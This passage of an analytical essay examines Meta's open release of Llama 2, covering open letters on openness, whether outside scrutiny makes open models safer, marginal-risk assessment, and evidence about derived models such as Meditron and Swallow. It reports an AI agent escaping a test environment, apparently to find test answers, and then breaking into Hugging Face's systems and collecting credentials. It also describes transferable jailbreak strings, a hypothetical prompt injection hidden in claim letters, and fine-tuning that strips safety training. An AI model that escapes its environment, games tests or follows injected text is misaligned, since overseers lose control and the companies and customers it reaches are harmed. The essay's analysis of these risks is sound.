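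Several prominent advocates of openness are missing from Meta's list. They include Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, although his colleague Chaumond signed; Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models; the AI researcher Andrew Ng; and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source that Llama 2's licence did not meet. Their absence does not prove that they objected, because Meta may never have asked them. Delangue was willing to sign a different letter alongside Reid Hoffman, who is on the list. In 2025 both backed a call for public data sets and small AI models, according to Kahn (2025), in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*.

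### The Mozilla statement of October 2023

Three months after Llama 2 came out, Biderman, Ng and Maffulli did sign a broader text, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) recounts that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, posted it the day after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Britain's AI safety summit opened the following day. The joint statement eventually gathered 1,821 signatures.

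The Mozilla statement supported openness without promoting any company's product, so signing it was not an endorsement of Llama 2. Its first signatories included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. LeCun and his Meta colleague Joelle Pineau also signed. Of the first 82 signatories, only Chaumond and the investor John Borthwick had also signed Meta's statement. Openness therefore had support well beyond the people on Meta's list.

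The signatories were also franker about danger, conceding that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities", since criminals can abuse them and unprepared developers can deploy them badly. They answered that the same is true of closed technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The first point is weak because the harm closed models can do does not settle whether open ones would add to it. The second is Meta's own argument, which the signatories asserted without giving an example.

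The signatories admitted they had different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI, and agreed only that openness would be critical to safety. A week later, two of them, Mozilla president Mark Surman and Camille François of Columbia University, took a more moderate line in *A Third Way on AI*. The statement had called openness "an antidote, not a poison", but they wrote that it was neither a silver bullet nor a danger, and that companies could even misuse open source to consolidate their power. They also wanted regulation and enforcement of competition law. They complained that established companies, such as social media platforms, had bought or shut down their competitors, a worry many people had about Meta.

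### The open-weight letter of July 2026

By 2026 a much larger group of companies had taken up the campaign for openness. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, asked American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Meta, Nvidia and IBM were among the first 25 signatories. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the signatories.

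OpenAI signed almost immediately and was among the 32 signatories in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published the next day. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. Signing did not oblige a company to publish anything, so OpenAI and Google could support other people's right to release weights while keeping their own best models closed.

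These signatories were organisations, so the letter represents corporate policy, unlike Meta's list of individuals. Academics had been the largest group in 2023, but no university is among the 270. Fewer than 270 independent parties agreed, because some of the signatories are connected. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points out that the American Innovators Network signed alongside Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the two firms that had led the creation of this lobbying group.

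Huxiu's title describes the letter as never mentioning Chinese AI. Three days before the letter appeared, the US Treasury secretary had accused Chinese developers of stealing from American closed models and proposed sanctions. Many American start-ups used cheap Chinese open-weight models, and Huxiu argues that the signatories were protecting their own businesses rather than speaking up for China. The letter defends distillation (training one model on another's outputs) but accepts that governments should act against unlawful copying.

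The companies wrote much more about the dangers than Meta's supporters had in 2023. They said open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of a model once they release it, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still opposed a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks. They added that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

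This argument is better than the one in the 2023 statement because it addresses the main objection, but it still has too little evidence behind it. AI News (2026) observed that the companies cited no data on incidents or on how often outsiders find flaws in open models, and that Nvidia, IBM and Dell would sell more equipment and services if such models flourished.

The companies relied instead on a comparison with open-source software, where they said transparency had proved safer than secrecy. Huxiu objects that the comparison is flawed. A programmer can read source code line by line and find mistakes, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. People can still test an open model and study its internals, which may well uncover faults.

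## Does outside scrutiny make an openly released model safer?

Outside scrutiny finds faults in open models, and sometimes in closed ones. It makes a released model safer only if somebody can fix those faults and the fixes reach the people who have copies. This works fairly well when a fault hurts the person running the model, who then has a strong reason to install the fix, but not when that person wants to exploit the fault.

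In its July 2023 announcement, Meta said it believed releasing models openly was safer because developers and researchers would stress-test them, "identifying and solving problems fast, as a community". Meta's own teams would learn from them and fix vulnerabilities.

Eight days later Zuckerberg gave investors a reason to believe this. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), he listed software and research models the company had already shared, including PyTorch, and said that outside contributions often improved safety and security, "since open source software is more scrutinized". His prepared remarks included no example of such an improvement. Llama 2 was too new for there to be one, so he was relying on experience with other products, and his reason was about ordinary software.

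The argument needs six things to be true:

1. More people can test an open model than a closed one.
2. They find faults that the developer missed.
3. They report the faults instead of keeping quiet or exploiting them.
4. Somebody can fix what they report.
5. The fix reaches the people who run the model.
6. The gain in safety is larger than the harm from any misuse that the release makes possible.

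In its announcement, Meta discussed testing the models, finding problems and fixing them. It also said it planned to release updated chat models, but publishing an update does not ensure that anyone installs it. The company acknowledged that AI "comes with risk" but did not compare the risk of release with the expected benefit.

### Who can test an open model

Openness plainly lets more people study a model, and in more ways. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, measured this in *The Use of Open Models in Research*. For each of eight families of open models, they collected up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract, then counted those that had used a model in a way that required its weights. They found 58 such papers out of 100 for Llama 2 and 258 across all eight families, or 242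 without the papers that appeared under more than one family.

In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt them, which means sending a model text and studying its reply. Researchers with a model's weights could also examine its internals, retrain it on new material, compress it or join it to another model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model or see a little of its internals, but Miller and colleagues found that this access was generally very limited.

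Prompting is enough to test how often a model gives a dangerous answer, but interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model's internal numbers produce its answers, need to see those numbers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that companies regularly retire closed models, so nobody can repeat experiments on them. A closed model's safeguards can also block legitimate work. Researchers who wanted to simulate human behaviour, for example, needed a model that would produce toxic speech.

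Not all of the 58 papers found a fault. Many studies that need weights are about speed, hardware or a specialised task, and Miller and colleagues counted uses, not safety improvements. Researchers also can't answer some questions with weights alone. For example, they need the training data to trace where a model picked up a bias.

Researchers who have access to a model may still lack the means to study it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues noted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that academics sometimes had too little computing power to run the most capable models, and that interpretability methods were not yet mature enough to work on the largest ones. Llama 2 was easier to study because it was smaller, and models of its size can run on a single specialised chip or a small cluster. But some behaviour appears only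 in the largest models, so a thorough study of Llama 2 could miss problems in GPT-4.

### What outsiders find, and whether they report it

Access to a model's weights can add a lot to outside scrutiny, as a 2023 discovery shows. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, to automatically generate strings of characters that made chatbots obey requests they should have refused. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

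Seger and colleagues treat this as a warning that publishing one model can expose weaknesses in others. An advocate of openness could reply that the closed models already had the weakness and their developers needed to know about it. Both are right, because the discovery was useful to attackers and defenders. The closed developers were better able to respond because they could change their models for every user at once.

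Adding testers may achieve less if they don't have the weights, and the kind of access they have may matter more than their number. OpenAI once offered the public $20,000 of credit in prizes for finding safety failures in ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 entries with little publicity, but said that few went beyond what its own red team already knew. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single contest in which OpenAI was judging its own product.

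Seger and colleagues separate simple bugs from more complicated safety problems. A company can pay people to report bugs, such as an interface glitch or a page that exposes private data, and then fix them cheaply. Open weights help more with problems nobody knows to look for, such as an ability that people discover months after release or that appears only after fine-tuning. Developers also find these problems the hardest to fix.

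People who find a fault do not always want it fixed. A business whose chatbot gives customers wrong answers will complain, but someone who enjoys getting forbidden answers from a model may keep quiet because a safety update would stop them. Seger and colleagues give the example of an image generator whose users want to keep making nude art, and so have a reason to refuse the update and sometimes to hide the fault that prompted it.

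Clegg's BlenderBot example shows outside scrutiny working as Meta hoped. Researchers reported that they could trick BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant to this. But anyone still running BlenderBot 2 would not have benefited from the improvement.

### Why weights are not like source code

Suppose a programmer reads a web server's source code and finds a line that copies an incoming message without checking its length. An attacker could send an overlong message and take control of the machine. The programmer adds a check, runs some tests and publishes the corrected code. The fault is in one place, a person can see it, and the correction removes it.

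Suppose Llama 2 gives dangerous advice about combining two medicines. The advice results from a vast number of weights acting together, not from any single line, and many of the same weights help the model answer harmless questions. Testers can discover the fault by asking about those medicines, but they cannot ask every possible question. Meta can train the model further on better answers, which makes the bad advice less likely but does not guarantee that it will never return under a different wording. The new training may also change answers to unrelated questions.

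Zuckerberg's comparison with open-source software therefore holds much better for testing than for repair. Many people can look for faults in an open-source program or an openly released model, but they cannot repair the model as precisely as the program.

Seger and colleagues make the comparison more systematically, using five questions from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They ask whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, whether many people will help to build defences, whether good solutions exist, and how hard those solutions are to spread.

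Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers. Attackers can often find security holes without the code, and a patch usually closes the hole completely and can arrive by automatic update. With a capable AI model, attackers learn far more from the weights than they could without them, fixes tend to be partial, and nobody can make users install one. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publication favours attackers more for AI than for software, and they expect this to vary between models.

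They based this conclusion on how the two technologies differ, not on a count of attacks. They also thought that open release had brought large net benefits for most AI up to 2023. They worried mainly about models likely to appear soon, which might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Clegg, who said that extremely powerful systems should stay locked away, could have agreed with much of this.

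### One fault in three systems

An insurer that uses AI to answer questions about claims could run into the same fault in three kinds of software. A claimant could hide a sentence in a letter, and the system could treat it as an instruction and reveal another customer's details.

If the insurer rents a closed model, only the developer can change the model. The insurer can filter the letters it sends and report the problem, but it has to wait for the developer to fix it. Once the developer retrains the model or adds a safeguard, every customer gets the improvement, including those who never heard of the fault and those who were exploiting it. If the developer decides the fault is unimportant, it stays in the model.

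The fault might instead be in an open-source library, a package of shared code that the insurer uses to read letters. Anyone can inspect the code and write a correction. The library's maintainers check the correction and publish a new version, which the insurer gets when it updates its software. Many programs update automatically, but this process is less reliable than Zuckerberg suggested. Seger and colleagues report that developers and users who rely on open-source code usually fail to install patches, sometimes because they don't know a patch exists or because the new version is incompatible with their other software.

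If a downloaded copy of Llama 2 has a fault, the insurer can try to repair it by fine-tuning its own copy without asking Meta, which is a real advantage over renting a model. Meta can also publish corrected weights, but the old version stays in use wherever nobody has replaced it. To replace its copy, the insurer has to hear about the new weights, download them, repeat the fine-tuning it did on ten years of correspondence, and test the result before using it. Another company may have built a product on the old weights and sold it to customers who don't know which model it contains.

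In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a company hosting a closed model can give everyone a fix, whereas updates to open weights work only if the developers who use them adopt them. When many products depend on a few open models, the same unfixed fault can cause failures in all of them. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Z.AI's commercial interest in openness makes the admission more credible.

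The insurer would probably install the update, because leaking customers' details could ruin the company. A fraudster using the same model to write convincing letters would not install an update that made it refuse. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training, either deliberately or by accident when a business trains the model on harmless material. Outside scrutiny can therefore make open models more reliable for honest users, but it does little to stop dishonest ones.

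### A release cannot be recalled

The weights of the largest Llama 2 model are ordinary computer files that take up about 129 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Meta could ask Hugging Face and other distributors to stop offering the model. But as Kapoor and colleagues point out, this would not affect existing copies, and their owners could share them directly with others. The first Llama had already spread this way against Meta's wishes.

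Seger and colleagues point out that there is no "undo" once a company releases a model's weights, even if the model proves dangerous. A company that is unsure about a model therefore has a reason to wait, since it can still release the weights later if the model proves harmless. Waiting also has drawbacks, because researchers and businesses go without the model and competitors may win its customers.

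Timing is a problem for Meta's argument. Most outsiders begin testing a model after its release, so they find its faults when nobody can withdraw it. Their findings can still improve later models and help careful users protect themselves, but they are much less useful when the model has an ability that should never have become public. If testers discovered that an open model could guide a beginner through making a weapon, criminals would also learn from their report which model to download.

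### Wendy Hall's nuclear bomb and Clegg's replies

In July 2023, Wendy Hall, who co-chaired a British government review of AI, said that nobody could regulate Meta's model and that releasing it was like "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg told the BBC the day after the release that this was "complete hyperbole", according to a Press Association report carried by LBC. He said firms were not in a position to choose whether to open models, because "models are being open-sourced all the time already".

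Meta executive Nick Clegg's best-known reply was that the models were "quite stupid". *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually …* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as explaining that they worked like enormous auto-fill tools, guessing the next word, with "no innate autonomous intelligence at all". He thought the warnings about existential threats concerned systems that did not yet exist.

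Clegg was right that Hall had exaggerated what Llama 2 could do. It scored well below GPT-4 on tests and was nothing like a working plan for a nuclear weapon. But Hall's comparison was also about control, since a published plan cannot be taken back, and the model's limited abilities do not answer that concern. Clegg's reply also slightly weakens Meta's own case, because outside scrutiny could not have prevented much serious harm if Llama 2 was too limited to cause it.

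Clegg also said that 350 people had stress-tested the models over several months. The testers were Meta's staff or people it had commissioned, so their work was evidence of Meta's care but not of outside scrutiny. According to the announcement, they had tested the fine-tuned chat models. Meta also released the pretrained versions, which lacked the chat models' safety training, and nobody could test in advance all the altered versions that other people would make.

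Clegg also claimed that Meta's models were safer than any other language models "which have been open-sourced", as Taylor quotes him. The report carried by LBC broadened this to say that Llama 2 was safer than any other language model on the internet, which would have included ChatGPT. Clegg's actual claim was narrower and more plausible. Few open models at the time came with as much safety training as Llama 2-Chat, and Meta could reasonably hope that people would choose it over cruder alternatives.

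### How much harm does a release add?

Meta's best answer on misuse comes from Clegg's remark that companies were already releasing models. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a criminal can write the same fraudulent email with another free model, withholding Llama 2 would not prevent the fraud.

Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step test in February 2024. A researcher should name the threat and who would carry it out, establish how much of the harm already happens, describe the existing defences, show how much open models add to the harm, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state any assumptions. For fraudulent emails, this means starting with the emails criminals already write and the filters that catch such emails, whether a person or a model wrote them. Showing that Llama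 2 can write a convincing email covers only part of the test.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven studies of misuse, covering targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, cloned voices, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. They found six of the seven analyses incomplete. Those six studies had not, on their own, shown that open models increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues added that this did not make them wrong.

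The researchers applied the same test to two threats themselves and got opposite results. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for security holes, because attackers already had tools for the job, defenders could use the models too, and they knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. They found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. People could adapt open image generators to depict a particular person, some of these models ran on a phone, and there were already victims.

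The second finding shows that an open model can do serious harm without being close to superintelligence, although it is not direct evidence against Llama 2, which produced only text. It also shows that whether "today's models" are dangerous is too general a question. Meta had made a similar judgement about voices when it decided not to release its speech model, Voicebox.

Joelle Pineau, one of the paper's 25 authors, worked at Meta, and others came from organisations that promote openness, including Mozilla and Hugging Face. The paper's finding that critics had not proved their case suited these employers. But its test is also hard for Meta to meet, since the company had not published a comparison of this kind for each threat when it said that opening its models was safer. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that their method could not weigh benefits against risks or account for unforeseen dangers.

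The evidence on biological weapons was also mixed. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to dangerous information compared with the internet. Seger and colleagues cited a 2023 warning from Anthropic that models without safeguards could help somebody misuse biology more than the internet alone could. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small at the time but might become serious within two or three years. These findings are compatible, because a model that is harmless by this measure can have a dangerous successor a few years later.

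Another weakness of using marginal risk to guide policy is that each company can point to the models others have already released and say that its own adds little risk. The next company can then point to that model too, so by Clegg's reasoning in 2023, every open model made the next one easier to justify. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable.

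The evidence remains incomplete. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still failed to compare models systematically with existing tools. They recommended a stricter limit for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities, because the developer of a closed model can still monitor and block its users. The largest open models need expensive computers, so many people can't alter them, but one well-equipped group can publish an altered version for everyone else to download.

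Official assessments from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report found misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and trace, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Tse and colleagues cite the same edition for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. Closed models are not very secure either. In tests that the *International AI Safety Report* described in November 2025, sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

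### Did Hugging Face use open models to patch its systems?

By August 2026, Zuckerberg had repeated the security argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay mostly about giving everyone access to superintelligence. He wrote that open-source systems had proved more secure because more people can find weaknesses and users can "easily upgrade". As a new example, he said that companies handling security incidents, like Hugging Face, had recently relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities".

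According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent broke into the company's systems in July through the software that processes data sets, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved between internal systems. The company's existing monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through warnings, detected the intrusion. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands.

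The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own computers. This let staff reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days and kept stolen credentials and other sensitive material inside the company. A later technical account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says open models, particularly GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code.

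Hugging Face lists its fix for the original vulnerability separately and does not credit an open model with it. Zuckerberg was therefore wrong about the patching, but right that an open model had helped a company defend itself. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) also overstated the role of GLM-5.2 by reporting that it had helped detect the attack. Hugging Face mentions using it only for the analysis that followed.

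The incident is good evidence that open weights can help defenders. Hugging Face could use a capable model for work that closed providers had blocked, without sending them its secrets. But it used GLM-5.2 as a tool, and nobody was looking for faults in the model or fixing them, so the incident is not an example of outside scrutiny improving a model. People should weigh this benefit to defenders against misuse, and one incident cannot show which is greater.

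Hugging Face did not know at first what kind of model had attacked it. The following week, OpenAI announced that the attack came from two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which had escaped from a test environment (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, but this does not show that publishing them would have been safer. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models.

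In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the search for security holes, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That judgement became outdated in July 2026, when an AI agent attacked a company, carrying out about 17,600 actions in less than five days and getting into its internal systems. An open model with similar abilities would make them available to criminals as well as to security teams.

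### Can outsiders test a model before its release?

Developers can get outside scrutiny without openly releasing a model, though Meta presented open release as the way to get it. Seger and colleagues recommend several methods that keep the weights under some control. A developer can give independent auditors early access, or offer approved researchers an API that lets them fine-tune the model and examine it more closely than ordinary customers can. It can release increasingly powerful versions through a paid API, monitoring how people use each one before releasing the next. It can also pay the public to report faults.

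The alternatives to open release all have drawbacks. A developer that chooses its own auditors can choose friendly ones, or exclude researchers who might embarrass it. Some researchers need to see more of the model than a paid API shows them. Letting selected people download the weights gives them much better access, but the files may leak, as the first Llama's did. Open release at least lets critics examine the model without the developer's permission.

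Early testing makes more difference because some of the strongest protections must be built in before release. Tse and colleagues report that developers can make a model safer by leaving hazardous material out of its original training data. In recent studies, this protection withstood later tampering much better than safety measures added after training, and it did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. It does not help if a user gives the model the missing information. A tester who finds dangerous knowledge in a model before release gives the developer a chance to remove it or hold the model back.

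Z.AI combined early testing with open release for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Researchers eventually got everything an immediate release would have given them, and Z.AI could still have stopped the release if its partners had found something alarming. But Z.AI chose the partners and made the final decision itself, so the public had to trust its judgement until the weights came out.

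## Did releasing the weights speed up innovation?

People who have a model's weights can build on it as well as test it. Llama 2 let universities and companies make specialised models for a small fraction of what Meta spent, and within months they had published thousands. It is much harder to show that they needed Llama 2 rather than somebody else's open model. The French company Mistral released good alternatives soon afterwards, so Llama 2 probably brought much of this work forward by months rather than years.

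In its July 2023 announcement, Meta promised that businesses, start-ups and researchers would get tools too large for most of them to build themselves. It was claiming that they would make things they otherwise would not, or make them sooner. It also expected to use their best ideas in its own systems.

Evidence that people used Llama 2 is not enough to show that releasing the weights sped up innovation. Habibi (2025) explains in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that the technology improves once if researchers merely swap an older open model for a better one, but keeps improving faster if the better model also leads them to do more research.

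### How free weights help people build

Developers save the most by skipping pretraining. Llama 2 is already trained on English text, so a hospital that wants a model to answer doctors' questions only needs to continue the training on medical text and then fine-tune the model on sample questions and answers.

The hospital can do this without sending patients' records to another company. Meta's *The future of AI* (2024) gives the example of Block, which was adding Llama to the customer support system for its payment service, Cash App. Block could customise the model for each use and keep its customers' data private.

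Developers can also make a model cheaper to run, usually through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to four shrinks the largest Llama 2 model from 129 gigabytes to roughly 32. The smaller model fits on much cheaper hardware but usually loses some quality. One person can do this and publish the smaller model for everyone else.

Many people now download models that others have repackaged. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4 per cent, went to those from lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers. A compressed version of a small Llama 3.2 model was also among the ten most downloaded.

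A popular model also gives programmers a reason to write tools for it. According to Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023), AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Google had made Llama 2 run faster on their hardware. When Meta released Code Llama, a version for programming, many cloud platforms could offer it within hours.

### What the adoption figures count

Meta's figures show wide interest in Llama, but not how many people built anything with it. The 100,000 requests for the first Llama were applications for access. Llama 2 attracted more than 150,000 download requests in its first week, according to Meta's vice president for generative AI, Al-Dahle (2023), in *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2*. These totals count someone who never ran the model the same as a company that built a product on it.

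By late September 2023, people had downloaded Llama-based models more than 30 million times through Hugging Face. Meta put the total at nearly 350 million in August 2024 and 650 million that December. Meta's *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* (2025) announced the billionth download in March 2025. These totals cover all Llama models, not just Llama 2, and the December total explicitly includes derivatives, which are models that other people made by modifying a Llama model.

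Hugging Face may record a download even when no one has downloaded the model. Its *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, usually a small settings file, including requests that ask only for information about the file. Software can therefore raise a model's download count without anyone using the model. Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads an old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test changes to their code.

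Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand (2026) note in *The ATOM Report* that a company may download a model from Hugging Face once, then serve any number of customers from its own computers. They still found that downloads rose and fell with other measures of use. This makes downloads more reliable for comparing models than for counting users.

Download totals depend heavily on how downloads are counted. When Meta announced its billion downloads in March 2025, Lambert and Brand's count for all the American models they followed was 177 million. They counted downloads of about 1,500 main models on Hugging Face from November 2023, leaving out most altered versions and removing suspicious spikes. Longpre and colleagues counted no more than one download per user per day and found 2.2 billion downloads over five years for 851,000 models of every kind. Meta may have included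 other websites and repeated downloads, so its figure is not necessarily wrong, but it is not a count of people or projects.

Derivatives are better evidence that people were building on the model, since somebody had to alter it and publish the result. Meta counted more than 7,000 on Hugging Face by September 2023 and more than 85,000 by the end of 2024. It said the early ones scored nearly 10 per cent better on common tests, on average. But many models on the site have few users. Longpre and colleagues found that only 851,000 of 1.88 million had at least 200 downloads. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

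Meta also reported that more than 3,500 business projects based on Llama 2 had started on Google's and Amazon's clouds, and that "tens of thousands" of start-ups were using or evaluating it. These figures are closer to what Meta had promised, but they include projects that might never have been finished and start-ups that might have decided against the model.

### A medical model from Switzerland

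Four months after the release, a team led by the Swiss university EPFL published Meditron, a pair of medical models built on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The team trained the models further on about 46,000 clinical guidelines, five million medical papers and the abstracts of 16 million more. They mixed in 1 per cent general text to keep the models from losing what they had learned in their original training (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, *MEDITRON-70B*, 2023).

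The Meditron team used 128 A100 chips, the type Meta had used to train Llama 2. At the speed they reported, the larger model needed about two weeks to process the training text, or some 42,000 chip-hours. Meta had spent 1.7 million chip-hours training the original, roughly 40 times as many. The Meditron estimate leaves out earlier experiments and later fine-tuning, and a cluster of 128 such chips is still expensive. But a university could do this work on its own computers, where it could not realistically have trained the original model.

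Meditron's larger model answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly on a test modelled on the American medical licensing examination. Across four medical tests it did better than GPT-3.5 and came within 5 per cent of GPT-4. But it was only 3 per cent ahead of the best model the team had fine-tuned directly from Llama 2, so most of its ability came from Meta's pretraining. Hernández Cano and colleagues advised against using Meditron in medical care without much more testing, including randomised trials.

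Other researchers later questioned whether the medical training had helped at all. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. Four of the seven medical language models it lists, including both Meditrons, were built from Llama 2. Nearly all the medical language models failed to improve consistently on the originals. The researchers warned that earlier tests could overstate the benefit of medical training because they used the same prompt wording for every model and didn't check whether small differences were due to chance.

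*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the original models they were adapted from. On questions about doctors' notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better than the originals in 33.3 per cent of comparisons and worse in 43.3 per cent. They did slightly better than the originals when the prompt had no examples.

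A hospital might therefore have done just as well with an unmodified Llama 2. That would still be a benefit of the release, but it means that having many derivatives isn't evidence of many improvements. Outsiders could make the comparison only because the weights were open, which let them run both the original and the altered model and find that the alteration had achieved little.

Researchers followed the Llama 2 version of Meditron with one built on Llama 3.1. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) then presented a process for making clinical models that outsiders can audit. Nobody outside Meta could fully audit a model based on Llama 2, because Meta kept Llama 2's training data private.

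### Japanese and other adaptations

Meta had tested Llama 2 only in English, which left plenty of work for speakers of other languages. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens suits English much better than Japanese, so the model breaks Japanese into many small pieces, which makes it slower and more expensive to use in Japanese.

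*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) describes how Japanese researchers built a family of models called Swallow by adding tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary and continuing its training, mostly on Japanese text. They had to keep Llama 2's design, including its number of layers, because further training does not change it. They compared Swallow with models from Japan and English-speaking countries on tasks in Japanese and English.

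The Swallow team's techniques were useful to others. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) credits their research with showing how a model can learn Japanese without losing its English. The paper describes fine-tuning a later Swallow model, based on Llama 3, on Japan's technical standards for rivers and sediment control. Meta had already paid for the pretraining and the Swallow team had added Japanese, so the new project could concentrate on the engineering.

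Some developers made larger gains with narrower training. GPT-4 was far ahead of Llama 2 in school mathematics and programming. But Habibi notes that two Llama-based models, MathCoder and WizardCoder, came close to GPT-4 or slightly beat it on one test in each subject, according to their developers. These results don't show that either model was as useful as GPT-4 for other tasks, though that may not matter to a business that needs only one.

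Similar work continued on Meta's later models. The Kenyan organisation Jacaranda Health built a Swahili model called UlizaLlama to improve a text-message service that supports maternal health care. Context's *Lack of African language AI tools deepens digital divide* describes the model as built on Llama 3.

### Would people have built these things anyway?

Habibi made the most careful attempt to estimate the effect of a Llama release. The study concerns the first Llama, which Meta offered to researchers in February 2023. Habibi counted the weekly contributions, mainly code changes, that about 6,400 language-model researchers made on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The comparison group was about 4,800 people who had worked on popular projects unrelated to AI. The sample did not include researchers employed by Meta.

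The language-model researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period. It dipped in the first week, perhaps because the researchers were trying out Llama instead of working on existing projects, and then climbed for several weeks before levelling off.

But in early 2023, excitement over ChatGPT, released a few months before, would have made these researchers busier without having the same effect on programmers outside AI. Habibi tested one rival explanation, the launch of GPT-4 on 14 March, by repeating the analysis using only the days before it. The increase was smaller but still present. However, Habibi had no data on who used Llama and warns against strong conclusions about cause.

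The increase in public code came mainly from academics, with no clear change among researchers in industry. This may be because the first Llama's licence ruled out commercial use. Llama 2 removed that obstacle for most businesses, so its effect on industry could have been larger, but Habibi did not measure it. Contributions on GitHub also measure effort rather than innovation, since a researcher can change a lot of code without inventing anything.

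*Position* (2025), which argues for requiring leading AI companies to release small models, calls the Llama releases a "natural experiment". It notes that the first Llama paper had about 15,800 academic citations and that more than 60 safety studies used Llama derivatives. But a natural experiment needs a comparison, such as similar researchers without access to the model. Citations alone cannot show what researchers would have done without Llama.

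Researchers and businesses had other open models when Llama 2 came out, including MPT and Falcon, which Touvron and colleagues compared with it. On the MMLU examination, the smallest Llama 2 scored 45.3, while the MPT and Falcon models of the same size scored about 26, hardly better than guessing. The largest Llama 2 scored 68.9, and the 40-billion-parameter Falcon scored 55.4. The small MPT was better at programming. Without Llama 2, businesses could still have built on open models, but those models would have been considerably worse.

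If Meta had not released Llama 2, developers would not have had to wait long for a better model. Lambert and Brand found that in January 2024, six months after Llama 2's release, 58 per cent of new derivatives (altered versions of existing models) were based on European models, which in practice meant Mistral's.

Miller and colleagues found similar evidence in research. They reviewed 100 papers on each model family and found that 66 of the Mistral papers needed the model's weights, compared with 58 for Llama 2 and only 12 for Falcon. Researchers evidently wanted a good model rather than just any open one, but Mistral's figure suggests that Llama 2 was not the only open model good enough for their work.

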